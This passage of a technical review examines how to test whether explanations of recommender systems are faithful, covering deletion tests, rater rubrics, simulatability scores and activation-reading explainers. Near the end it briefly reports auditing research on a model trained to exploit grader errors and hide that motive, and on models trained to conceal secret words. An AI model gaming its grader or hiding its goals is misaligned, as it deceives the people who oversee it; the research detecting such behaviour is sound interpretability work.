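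Yao and colleagues tested their score against human opinion. They showed 400 people (16 were later excluded) invented histories of nine films, along with a recommendation and a three-film explanation. The score's correlation with how well people felt they understood the recommendation was 0.44 with full retraining and 0.42 with the approximation. The correlation was 0.36 for genre overlap and 0.31 for similarity between item vectors. These correlations are based on only 12 explanations, too few to establish that one score is better than another.

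The participants' ratings can't validate a removal test as a measure of faithfulness, because participants had no access to the recommender. Their ratings of whether an explanation helped them understand how the system works tracked genre overlap (0.46) more closely than the effect of actual deletions (0.37), and several wrote that the genres matched. But the recommender was a matrix-factorisation model fitted to user ratings, with no information about genre.

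### Deleting the same items for a surrogate

So far the tests have applied to explainers that point to items in a history. A surrogate makes predictions of its own, which allows a more direct comparison. One deletes the same items from the input of both models and compares the changes:

$$\Delta_f(E) = f(x, y) - f(x_{-E}, y), \qquad \Delta_g(E) = g(x, y) - g(x_{-E}, y),$$

where $x_{-E}$ is the history without the items *E*. Suppose a surrogate for the stove recommender also uses σ(*s* − 2), but adds 2.5 for the tent, 1 for the sleeping bag, 0.5 for the kettle and nothing for the charger or the novel. Both models give the stove 0.88 on the full history, so their output agreement for this customer is perfect.

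| Purchase deleted | Fall in the recommender's score | Fall in the surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Phone charger | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Tent | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Sleeping bag | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Kettle | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Novel | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five deletions reveal a difference that would not have appeared with any number of identical customers. Similarly, deleting the co-watched films showed a difference between the two models in the 1,000-user example.

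The comparison should include deletions that neither model's explanation suggests. If the researcher deletes only the items in the surrogate's explanation, a surrogate that correctly includes the tent but omits the charger will look better than it is. The comparison should also include deleting items in pairs. When either of two chargers is enough for the recommendation, deleting one doesn't change *f*'s output, so a surrogate that doesn't use chargers will match *f* until both are deleted. A history of 20 purchases has 20 single deletions and 190 pairs, so testing all of them is usually feasible.

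The control with a second recommender, trained separately on the same purchases, also applies here. If the second recommender's changes match those of *f* at least as well as the surrogate's do, the surrogate's match isn't evidence that it learned anything specific to *f*.

This test cannot be applied to the usual form of LIME-RS, because its formula never receives the user's history. RecExplainer's behaviour-aligned version takes item titles as input, so a researcher could remove a title from its prompt and the same item from SASRec's input, then check whether the yes-or-no answers change together. The intention-aligned version receives SASRec's own user vector, so a deletion would reach it through that vector. The two models' outputs would then tend to change together as long as the explainer could interpret the vector, even if it had not learned how SASRec computes that vector from a history.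 With either version, the test checks only the explainer's answers, not its written reasons.

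## Judging explanations written in prose

Removal tests suit explanations that list purchases, because a researcher can delete a purchase and run the recommender again. An explanation such as "The user prefers gaming accessories to games" describes a taste, and a researcher can't delete a taste from the input of a recommender that works from item IDs. Researchers who build language-model explainers have therefore often asked people, or another language model, to rate the text itself.

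### How raters scored RecExplainer

Lei and colleagues asked each of five language models whether a user would like an item, and why. Raters scored each response from 0 to 3. A response got 0 if its yes-or-no answer differed from the recommender's. It got 1 if the answer matched but the explanation was missing, irrelevant or partly invented, and 2 if the explanation fitted the user's history but wasn't very persuasive or informative. A score of 3 required a summary of the user's habits and a thorough analysis of how well the item suited them.

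GPT-4 applied this rubric to 500 cases per dataset. Three master's students specialising in recommender systems applied it to 120 cases from Video Games, without knowing which model had written which text. These are GPT-4's average ratings:

| Explainer | Video Games | Movies & TV | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, not fine-tuned | 2.07 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| ChatGPT | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| Intention alignment | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.34 |
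| Behaviour alignment | 2.32 | 2.14 | 2.47 |
| Hybrid alignment | 2.52 | 2.22 | 2.49 |

Intention alignment received the lowest ratings everywhere, below even a Vicuna model that had never been trained on the recommender. Yet on Video Games it had matched the recommender's first choices and yes-or-no answers more often than the other two versions. Lei and colleagues attribute its low ratings to invented purchases. In one published example, it correctly answers that the user won't like a game, but cites as evidence a Nunchuk controller and a Logitech keyboard that the user never bought. The rubric gives such an explanation at most 1 point.

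The raters saw the user's history, the item, the recommender's yes or no, and the text. They didn't know what had moved the recommender's score, so they couldn't check whether the stated reason was the real one. In the camping example, a well-written paragraph about the tent could earn 3 points, while one that correctly named the phone charger would probably get 1, because a charger looks irrelevant to a stove. The ratings combine output agreement with plausibility, so they don't show which version of RecExplainer is the most faithful.

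GPT-4 also doesn't seem to have applied the rubric strictly. A wrong answer scores 0 and a right one at most 3, so Vicuna's average of 2.07 requires right answers in at least 69% of cases. In the yes-or-no test on the same dataset, Vicuna was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Lei and colleagues observe that the models without fine-tuning tended to give ambiguous answers and to receive 2 points. In the published example, Vicuna's answer describes the match between user and game as "moderate", which is neither a yes nor a no. A different mix of cases could also explain part of the gap between the two tests.

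GPT-4 and the students ranked the five models in the same order. Agreement on individual texts was weaker. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 between pairs of students and 0.32 between GPT-4 and a student. This is some evidence that GPT-4 can replace human raters for this rubric, but neither GPT-4 nor the students had any way to recognise an unfaithful explanation.

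### Well-rated explanations with invented reasons

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared ratings of explanations for recommendations whose actual reasons they knew. Their film recommender searches a graph and returns the path it followed, such as from *Interstellar* through the genre "drama film" to *Dark Water*. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, used 18 prompts to write explanations for each of 989 recommendations. Some prompts included the path, some the user's viewing history, and some neither. When a prompt had no information about the user, the model invented a history or a favourite genre.

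Fourteen language models rated all the explanations, and 216 people rated a sample from five of the prompts. Both groups scored six qualities from 1 to 5, including transparency, persuasiveness and whether the explanation helped the rater understand the recommendation. Every prompt contained the film's title, and the table shows what else each one contained.

| Information in the prompt | People's average | Language models' average |
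|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, goal of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, goal of transparency, viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to explanations written without any information about the user's tastes or the recommender. Both people and language models gave the lowest ratings to the only explanations in the sample that used the recommender's real path.

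Length accounts for some of this, since the path explanations averaged one sentence of about 28 words and both groups rated longer texts higher. It probably isn't the whole reason, because the language models rated longer explanations that combined the path with other information only about 0.25 points above the short ones. The participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, so they could miss a false claim, such as that the user loves westerns, that the user would notice.

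Individual ratings varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, never exceeded 0.11 among people who had seen explanations from the same prompt. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using large language models to shortlist explanation styles for a user study, and checking the facts separately because neither people nor the models reliably notice false statements. GPT-4's ratings of RecExplainer may also miss false statements.

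### Recovering the score from the text

Lei and colleagues also tested whether the recommender's scores could be predicted from the explanations alone. They collected 2,500 explanations each from Vicuna, ChatGPT and the hybrid RecExplainer, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the scores from four fifths of each set. On Video Games, the mean squared error on the remaining fifth was 3.70 for Vicuna's explanations, 3.48 for ChatGPT's and 1.28 for RecExplainer's. They conclude that RecExplainer draws on its understanding of the recommender when it writes explanations.

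The error could also be lower because the texts contain the verdict. The published texts from the hybrid version open with "Yes" or "No", and Lei and colleagues describe no step that removes this answer before BERT reads the text.

We can estimate how much the first word is worth. Suppose the pairs of users and items came from the same source as in the yes-or-no test, half from the top 20% of the recommender's scores and half from the bottom 50%. Let *B* be the share of the variance in scores that is due to the difference between these two groups, and *p* the probability that the explainer's answer is right. If its mistakes fall at random, knowing the answer reduces the squared error by the fraction

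$$B\,(2p-1)^2 .$$

The second factor is 1 for an explainer that is always right and 0 for one that guesses. If the recommender's scores follow a bell curve, *B* is about 0.81. In the table, *p* comes from the hybrid version's accuracy in the yes-or-no test, and Vicuna's error stands in for the error of a text with no information about the score.

| Dataset | Error, Vicuna | Error, RecExplainer | Actual reduction | Accuracy of yes or no | Reduction expected from the answer alone |
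|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Games | 3.70 | 1.28 | 65% | 91.9% | 57% |
| Movies & TV | 2.84 | 1.92 | 32% | 81.1% | 31% |
| Steam | 0.97 | 0.32 | 66% | 98.2% | 75% |

The estimate is rough, but it reproduces the pattern, including the much smaller gain on Movies & TV, where RecExplainer's answers were wrong most often. The reasons may have added some information on Video Games, but on the other two datasets the answer alone would have been roughly enough to explain the gain.

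Training a second BERT on only the yes or no would show whether the rest of the text helps, since any further reduction with the full text would have to come from the rest. Deleting the first word wouldn't be enough, because a phrase such as "does not align with the user's gaming preferences" also reveals the verdict, much as a selector can reveal an answer through its choice of inputs.

A second BERT-based test has a similar weakness. Lei and colleagues trained BERT to recognise which model had written a text, and it easily distinguished RecExplainer's explanations from the others. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning produced distinct explanations. But BERT could easily tell a firm "No, the user does not like the item" from Vicuna's hedging without using the reasons that follow.

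### Reasons about consoles from a model that sees IDs

In the example with the invented keyboard, the user had bought a charging kit for an Xbox controller, two adapters and a Nintendo console with *Mario Kart*. SASRec didn't recommend *Far Cry 2* for the Xbox 360. The behaviour-aligned explainer's explanation was that the user prefers accessories to games and has bought nothing for the Xbox 360. The hybrid version's explanation also included accessories, along with the claim that the game was wrong for the user's platform because the user strongly prefers Xbox and Nintendo. Lei and colleagues describe both explanations as convincing, but a preference for Xbox is, if anything, a reason to recommend an Xbox game.

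SASRec never receives the words "Xbox" or "accessory", but its vectors could still reflect both concepts, because people who buy one adapter may tend to buy others. "Prefers accessories" might therefore be a fair description of a pattern that lowered the score of *Far Cry 2*, or it might be a guess that any language model could make from the titles.

The same applies to *Tales of Symphonia Chronicles*, which RecExplainer justified by console or by genre depending on the instruction. Both reasons could be partly true. A researcher could test them directly by changing the user's history, which includes *Burnout Paradise* and *Far Cry 3* for the PlayStation 3. If the catalogue also lists the Xbox versions, substituting them would change the console but keep the genre. A large fall in SASRec's score for the recommended game would support the console explanation. Replacing *Diablo III* with a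 racing game for the same console would test the genre explanation. Lei and colleagues checked only that the explainer's "yes" matched SASRec's recommendation under both instructions.

### Helping an observer predict the output

An explanation of how a model works should help people predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. But an observer can also predict correctly without learning anything from the stated reasons, by guessing from the input or by reading the answer in the explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a score that accounts for both.

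For each case *i*, the observer makes three predictions. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the observer is right with both the input and the explanation, $b_i$ be 1 if the observer is right with the input alone, and $k_i$ be 1 if the observer is right with the explanation alone. Explanations with $k_i = 1$ count as leaking. The score is the average gain from the explanation, calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and then averaged with equal weight:

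$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k} (a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1).$$

Suppose an observer who sees only the history and the item correctly predicts a recommender's yes or no in 60 of 100 cases. With the explanation as well, the observer is right in 90, an apparent gain of 30 percentage points. Now suppose that 80 of the explanations leak, meaning that they give the answer away. In those cases, accuracy rises from 48 out of 80 to 80 out of 80, a gain of 40 points. In the other 20, the explanations do slight harm, and accuracy falls from 12 out of 20 to 10 out of 20, a loss of 10 points. The adjusted score is the average of these two changes, (40 − 10)/2 = 15 points, which is half the apparent gain.

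Hase and colleagues used a language model, T5, as the observer and compared its results with those of people. They tested explanations of answers to common-sense questions and of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on the first task and 97% on the second, so leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, but it does make the observer's success weak evidence about the reasons behind an answer.

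The adjustment limits the reward for leakage but doesn't remove it. In the example, an explanation consisting only of a correct "yes" would belong to the leaking group and contribute to the gain of 0.40 there. If every RecExplainer text opens with a verdict, the non-leaking group mostly contains texts whose verdict was wrong, so the loss in that group reflects wrong verdicts instead of poor reasons. When the explainer is a surrogate, the observer also has to predict the recommender's output, because predicting the explainer's own answer would only test how well the text describes the explainer.

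### Predicting answers to other questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, largely avoid verdict leakage by asking observers to predict the model's answers to questions other than the one explained. In one example, GPT-4 answers that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because most people there are Muslim and pork is uncommon. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that pork belly is not hard to find, so the explanation misled the reader about GPT-4 even though it was sensible.

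In the test, a language model writes several related questions for each explanation. People then work out what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question, and the researchers discard the questions with no implied answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model being explained gives the implied answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher for an explanation that applies to a wide range of cases.

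For a recommender, altered histories can replace related questions. In the stove example, the question could be whether the stove stays in the top three. We could then compare the explanation that the customer bought a tent and a sleeping bag with the explanation that the customer bought a phone charger.

| Change to the history | Stove's score | Still in the top three? | Expected from "tent and sleeping bag" | Expected from "charger" |
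|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the charger | 0.27 | No | Yes | No |
| Remove the tent and sleeping bag | 0.77 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remove the novel | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the charger, tent and sleeping bag | 0.14 | No | No | No |
| Remove the tent | 0.82 | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The first explanation implies nothing definite about a customer with a sleeping bag and no tent, so we don't count the last row for it. Its precision is 2/4 = 0.5, and the charger explanation's is 5/5 = 1. If we measure the similarity of two histories by the fraction of their combined items that appear in both, generality is 0.54 for the first explanation and 0.48 for the charger explanation. Generality depends only on how varied the histories are, so it can be higher for the worse explanation.

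Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, which they call low because guessing would often be right about half the time. Having the models reason before answering was not much better than having them explain afterwards. Precision didn't correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict. To check the method, they made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect clearly wrong explanations.

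This test suits prose because it doesn't require the explanation to list purchases. If RecExplainer generates the explanation that a user prefers accessories, a researcher can replace accessories with games in the history and check whether SASRec's scores for games rise. But the result depends on the histories chosen. In the first table row, the charger and the camping gear point to different answers. Without such rows, both explanations would score equally well, just as two surrogates can match the same log. Readers also use their own knowledge to decide what an explanation implies, and that knowledge may differ from what the recommender has learned.

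A baseline without the explanation would also help. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after reading its explanation. For the stove, most people would probably guess from the item titles alone that the tent matters, so an explanation about the tent would change few of their predictions, while the charger explanation would improve them.

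### Writing from measured contributions

A developer can first measure which features mattered and then have a language model describe them, instead of testing free text afterwards. *FIRE* does this for its own recommender. A language model reads customers' reviews and extracts what each user needs, such as reliable service, and what each item offers, such as spacious bathrooms. The system groups similar phrases, counts how often each group appears for a user or item, and adds up the accompanying ratings. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative. SHAP then estimates each feature's contribution, and the language model describes at most five of the most influential features in 20 to 30 words.

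The recommender was about as accurate as the systems it was compared with. On F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, where the best other systems scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63. The features have names, so a sentence about bathrooms can refer to something the recommender used. This is an advantage over asking a language model to describe item IDs, but a company whose recommender uses only IDs would have to replace that recommender to get it.

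The final step can still introduce errors. *FIRE* selects features by the absolute size of their contributions, so the list can include features that counted against the prediction. The paper's description of the prompt lists the features' names, the predicted opinion and the desired structure, but doesn't mention whether each feature raised or lowered the score, so the language model could present a drawback as an attraction. The model also has to connect a user's need with a feature of the item, although SHAP gives only a separate contribution for each feature. One failed explanation matches the user's wish for convenient dining with an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms.

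The evaluation doesn't check for such errors. Its alignment scores compare the needs and features in an explanation with those in the user's review, not with the features that SHAP selected. By this measure, the explanations named the right user need in 50% to 57% of test cases and the right item feature in 24% to 50%. A review is an odd standard, since the same paper argues against treating reviews as explanations. An explanation that listed the SHAP features perfectly would score badly if the user wrote about something else. Comparing each explanation with its own SHAP list, including the direction of each contribution, would be easy and much more relevant.

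In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind for recommendations of groceries that a customer has bought before. They used 28 features, such as the number of days since the last purchase and the usual interval between purchases. A language model received these values for one customer and one product. It had to estimate how likely the customer was to buy the product again, name exactly three features that supported the estimate, and write a short explanation. It had no access to the study's two trained recommenders, a set of decision trees and a neural network.

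In 3,599 explanations from Instacart, a grocery delivery service, about 95% of the types of reason in the text corresponded to a named feature, and 99.6% of the explanations passed the check on numbers. But the text left out about a quarter of the types of reason that the named features implied.

To test whether the named features mattered, Cao and colleagues replaced their values with typical ones, ran the trained recommenders again, and measured how much worse the rankings predicted customers' next purchases. The table shows the fall in nDCG over the top five products for the decision trees. TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for decision trees. Integrated gradients, a path-integration method, was applied to the neural network, so its features came from a different model than the trees.

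| Source of the three features | Instacart | Carbo-Loading | Proprietary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.0065 | 0.0073 | 0.0188 |
| TreeSHAP | 0.0388 | 0.0841 | 0.1258 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.0361 | 0.1117 | 0.1470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0116 | −0.0151 | 0.0735 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0459 | −0.0323 | 0.0589 |
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 0.0226 | 0.0115 | 0.1015 |

On Instacart, hiding the features GPT-4o chose hurt the ranking slightly more than hiding those TreeSHAP chose, but on Carbo-Loading, a public dataset with far fewer products, hiding GPT-4o's features improved the ranking. The revised prompt, which added percentiles to the raw values, helped on all 18 measures for the proprietary data but on only 7 of 18 for Instacart. Each dataset had just 100 customers in this test, so small differences mean little. The language models could describe features accurately but were much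 less reliable at choosing them.

The masking test measures whether features help predict purchases, not whether the recommender used them. If a recommender relies on a misleading feature, hiding that feature improves the rankings, so an explanation that correctly names it gets a negative score. Measuring the change in the recommender's own scores would avoid this. Redundant features are also a problem, because the 28 features include purchase counts for the last 30, 60 and 90 days, and hiding one leaves most of its information in the other two. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't establish faithfulness, and that fixed sentence templates might describe the features just as well as a language model.

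### Facts about the item and the user

Other checks compare an explanation with what is known about the product or the customer. In *Sur la Cohérence Factuelle des Modèles de Recommendation Explicables*, Kabongo and Guigue used language models to extract individual statements from Amazon reviews and compared them with the explanations of six systems. The explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, but a language model judged their factual precision to be only 4% to 33%. High similarity scores are easy to achieve. *FIRE* gives the example of a scrambled sentence ending in "city view love I" that scores 0.94 against the original.

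A statement can be true of the item and still be a poor reason for a particular user. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, give the example of a prison drama recommended to someone who likes comforting films, with an explanation that praises its realistic suffering. They count a feature as a preference error if it is neither among the features the user has reviewed favourably nor similar enough to them. When a system called G-Refer explained book recommendations, 11% of the features it mentioned were factually wrong and 46% were preference errors. Wang and Liu's system, PURE, reduced these to 10% and 17% by choosing evidence that fits the user's tastes before the language model writes the explanation.

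That makes explanations more relevant to the customer, but it can remove the true reason. If a recommender suggested the prison drama because viewers of comforting films often watch it too, an explanation about hope and friendship would pass both checks. The paragraph about a camping trip would pass too, since the stove is camping equipment and the customer owns a tent. An explanation that correctly named the phone charger could count as a preference error.

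## Tests of whether the explainer uses the recommender's internal signals

An explainer that receives the recommender's vectors may not use them. Lei and colleagues suspected that the hybrid version of RecExplainer relied too much on the titles in its prompt and too little on the user's vector. If so, it would explain a recommended camping stove using what any language model associates with tents, even though the prompt also contained the user's vector.

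Much of the evidence on this problem comes from language models trained to describe another language model's activations, which are the vectors a model computes at each layer as it processes text. These activations are roughly analogous to the user vectors in RecExplainer.

### Swapping one user's vector for another's

The most direct test swaps one user's vector for another's while keeping the prompt text the same. It needs two users, say Dana and Emil, for whom the recommender gives different answers about the same items. The researcher first gives the explainer Dana's titles and vector, then replaces the vector with Emil's. A two-tower recommender scores items from the user vector, so the correct answer after the swap is the one it gives for Emil. A faithful explainer should switch to that answer, while one that guesses from the titles will answer as before.

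Suppose Dana's vector is (1.2, 0.5) and Emil's is (−0.4, 1.0). Item 4071, with vector (1.0, 0.4), scores 1.4 for Dana and 0 for Emil. Item 88, with vector (0.2, 1.0), scores 0.74 for Dana and 0.92 for Emil. After the researcher replaces Dana's vector with Emil's, the explainer should prefer item 88. The researcher can also move the vector from Dana's to Emil's in small steps. The scores change linearly and the two items tie about 42% of the way along, so the explainer's preference should switch from item 4071 to item 88 near that point.

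Swapping in the vector of a third user, whose scores are nearly the same as Dana's, should not change the explainer's answer. Without this control, an explainer that reacts to any disturbance would look sensitive to the vector's content. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" is also better than comparing the final answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes an explainer that was right only 50% of the time on a yes-or-no task because it nearly always answered "no". Its probability of "yes" was still higher for a true case than for a false one about 83% of the time.

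The main weakness of the swap is that it pairs titles and a vector that can conflict. During training, the two always belonged to the same person, so the loss didn't determine which the explainer should follow in a conflict. An explainer that follows the titles when the two conflict might still use the vector when they agree. Choosing pairs of users with nearly identical histories but different recommendations reduces this conflict.

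Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the explainers in the closest published experiments. They built on LatentQA, an earlier method that teaches a language model to answer questions about activations from conversations whose hidden instructions the researchers know, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Karvonen and colleagues added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words before or after an activation, for about a million examples in all. The explainer, which they call an oracle, receives an activation *v* at a placeholder token. If the token's own state is *h*, it becomes

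$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

so the added vector always has the same length as *h*.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested a released oracle on identical words with different underlying activations. A language model had worked through maths problems, some complete and some lacking a necessary figure. The researchers took 54 fragments of its reasoning that could appear in either case and asked the oracle whether information was missing. It gave the same answer in both conditions for 53 of them. In another experiment, they changed an earlier step in the model's reasoning but kept the probed words the same. The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but each time it did, it repeated a keyword from just before the probed words.

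A different kind of explainer did much better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied four released describers to copies of the models the describers were built for. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word, either moon, ship or snow, without saying it. The descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. The text was the same for every copy, so the difference must have come from the activations.

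The two results are compatible. Fine-tuning a model around one secret word probably leaves a much stronger trace than a missing number in a maths problem, and the oracle may have failed because the fragments' activations held little information about what was missing. That explanation doesn't apply to a two-tower recommender, because the user and item vectors determine the scores exactly. If swapping a vector doesn't change the explainer's answer accordingly, the explainer is at fault.

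### Comparing with an explainer that gets only text

In a text-only control, researchers train two explainers as similarly as possible, one with titles and vectors and the other with titles alone, then ask both the same questions. If the vectors matter, the explainer that receives them should match the recommender more often, especially where the titles are misleading.

Lei and colleagues' results on a real recommender allow a comparison of this kind. Vectors alone (intention alignment) did better than titles alone (behaviour alignment), and the table shows how much of that improvement the hybrid version kept. The figure would be 0% if adding vectors to the titles made no difference, and 100% if the hybrid version did as well as vectors alone.

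| Task | Video Games | Movies & TV | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the recommender's first choice | 61% | 71% | 16% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 81% | 50% | 75% |
| Ranking five items | 120% | 48% | 88% |

The hybrid version did better than the text-only version in all nine cases, so it probably doesn't ignore the vectors. But in eight of the nine, the hybrid version, which adds titles to the prompt, did worse than the vector-only version, which supports Lei and colleagues' suspicion. The comparison is imperfect because the hybrid version also trained on more kinds of question. A cleaner test would be to run the trained hybrid model with and without the vector. Its training included prompts with titles only, so it would be familiar with both kinds of input.

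Using the same trained model matters because fine-tuning can change an explainer's answers regardless of which vectors it receives. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle about topics that Chinese language models censor. Its answers sometimes revealed more when it received no activations than when it received real ones. The researchers suggest that the oracle's training had loosened the censorship in the model it was built from.

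A text-only explainer can also do well by reproducing what SASRec does. SASRec computes its user vector from the history, so a model that imitated it perfectly could get every answer right from the titles in order. If an explainer given the vectors scores the same as a text-only one, the test therefore doesn't establish whether it uses them.

Several tests of activation explainers can be done equally well without reading the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used questions about six sets of simple facts, such as countries' currencies. A LatentQA explainer that read the activations of Llama 3.1 answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. An ordinary copy of Llama that read only the original text also scored 64%. With Ministral, the text-only copy scored 68% and the explainer 61%.

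An explainer that never receives the text may still reconstruct it from the activations and answer from the reconstruction, a shortcut called text inversion. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama, which again averaged 64%. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses inversion deliberately. It reconstructs the text first and has a frozen model answer questions about it, which improved the recovery of a text's gist by up to 17 percentage points. This is a good way to learn what an activation contains, but a reconstructed purchase history wouldn't show which purchase the recommender relied on.

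Text inversion is probably less of a problem for RecExplainer, since the version given only vectors recovered few of a user's past titles. That version could still infer something vaguer, such as that the user likes role-playing games, and invent the rest.

Activations can add information that the text-only model can't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the language model Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of the 32 phrasings tested, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. A weak text-only model makes activations look more useful than they are, so the control should use the strongest model available.

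Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A recommender's user vector probably has the same limitation. Two customers can have nearly the same vector even if one bought one phone charger and the other bought two. Deleting one charger might remove the stove recommendation for the first customer but not for the second. An explainer that reads the vector perfectly still couldn't tell these customers apart, so it would need each customer's history, or the states that SASRec computes for each item in that history.

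### Recommenders with a planted rule

Researchers can know the reasons for a recommender's choices if they build it to follow a rule they chose. Chanson and colleagues did this to test whether LIME-RS could find ten known films. To test an explainer that writes prose, researchers should give one recommender a rule that common sense wouldn't suggest and a second recommender the sensible rule.

Imagine two shops that represent each customer by two numbers, how many chargers and how many camping products they have bought. Shop A gives the camping stove the vector (2, 0), so only charger purchases affect its score. Shop B gives it (0, 2), so only camping purchases do. Both shops recommend the stove if it scores above 1.

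| Purchases | User vector | Score in shop A | Score in shop B | True reason in A | True reason in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger, tent | (1, 1) | 2, recommended | 2, recommended | Has a charger | Has camping gear |
| Charger, novel | (1, 0) | 2, recommended | 0, not recommended | Has a charger | No camping gear |
| Tent, novel | (0, 1) | 0, not recommended | 2, recommended | No charger | Has camping gear |
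| Novel | (0, 0) | 0, not recommended | 0, not recommended | No charger | No camping gear |

The researcher trains one explainer for each shop on titles, vectors and the shop's answers, without giving it any reasons. Both explainers then explain the stove recommendation to 100 customers who own a charger and a tent. These customers have the same titles, user vectors and recommendation in both shops. A faithful explainer should name the charger in shop A and the tent in shop B.

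Suppose the explainer for shop A names the charger in 10 explanations and the tent in 90, while the explainer for shop B names the charger in 5 and the tent in 95. A test of shop B alone would suggest that the explanations were 95% accurate. But changing the rule changed how often the explainer named the tent by only 5 percentage points, so most of the apparent accuracy came from the association between tents and stoves.

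Shop A also shows that a customer's vector can contain information the recommender doesn't use when scoring an item. "This customer likes camping" is a fair description of the vector (1, 1), but the stove's vector has a zero in the camping entry, so that preference doesn't affect the stove's score.

Success on such a simple rule would be weak evidence about a recommender with 256 learned entries per vector. A researcher could instead plant the rule in purchase data and train an ordinary recommender on that data. The recommender might learn a different rule, so the researcher would first have to check that it responds as intended when purchases are deleted.

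Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment with planted facts. They trained a language model on biographies of invented people, then asked a LatentQA explainer to read the facts from the language model's activations. When the facts matched stereotypes about the people's names, the explainer got 72% of the countries right. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it got 3% right. When the names and facts were entirely made up, it got none right in any of six categories.

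They then planted the made-up facts in the explainer instead of the model it was describing. A faithful explainer should have failed to give the planted answers, but this one gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the category. Some of those would be lucky guesses, since each category had at most ten possible answers, but the explainer could only have learned the made-up answers from its own training.

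More varied training helped somewhat. On Karvonen and colleagues' version of the shuffled test, their oracles got about 14% of facts right for three open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. They got 35% right for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles also recovered 21% of secret words from models trained to conceal them, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals.

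Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested something closer to a planted reason. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in the model that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the model's hidden motive without access to the training data. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the motive.

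An explainer for a recommender can't inherit the planted rule this way, because it doesn't start as a copy of the recommender. But it has a lot of prior knowledge about films, games and tents, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that it will often base its explanations on that knowledge when the vector is hard to read.

### Exchanging states inside both models

An interchange intervention takes an internal state from a model's run on one input, inserts it into the run on another input, and records the new output. To compare a recommender with its explainer, the researcher makes matching exchanges in both. Let *s* be a state in the recommender, *t* the state in the explainer that is supposed to correspond to it, and *a* and *b* two users. The test compares

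$$f(a;\, s \leftarrow s_b) \quad \text{with} \quad g(a;\, t \leftarrow t_b).$$

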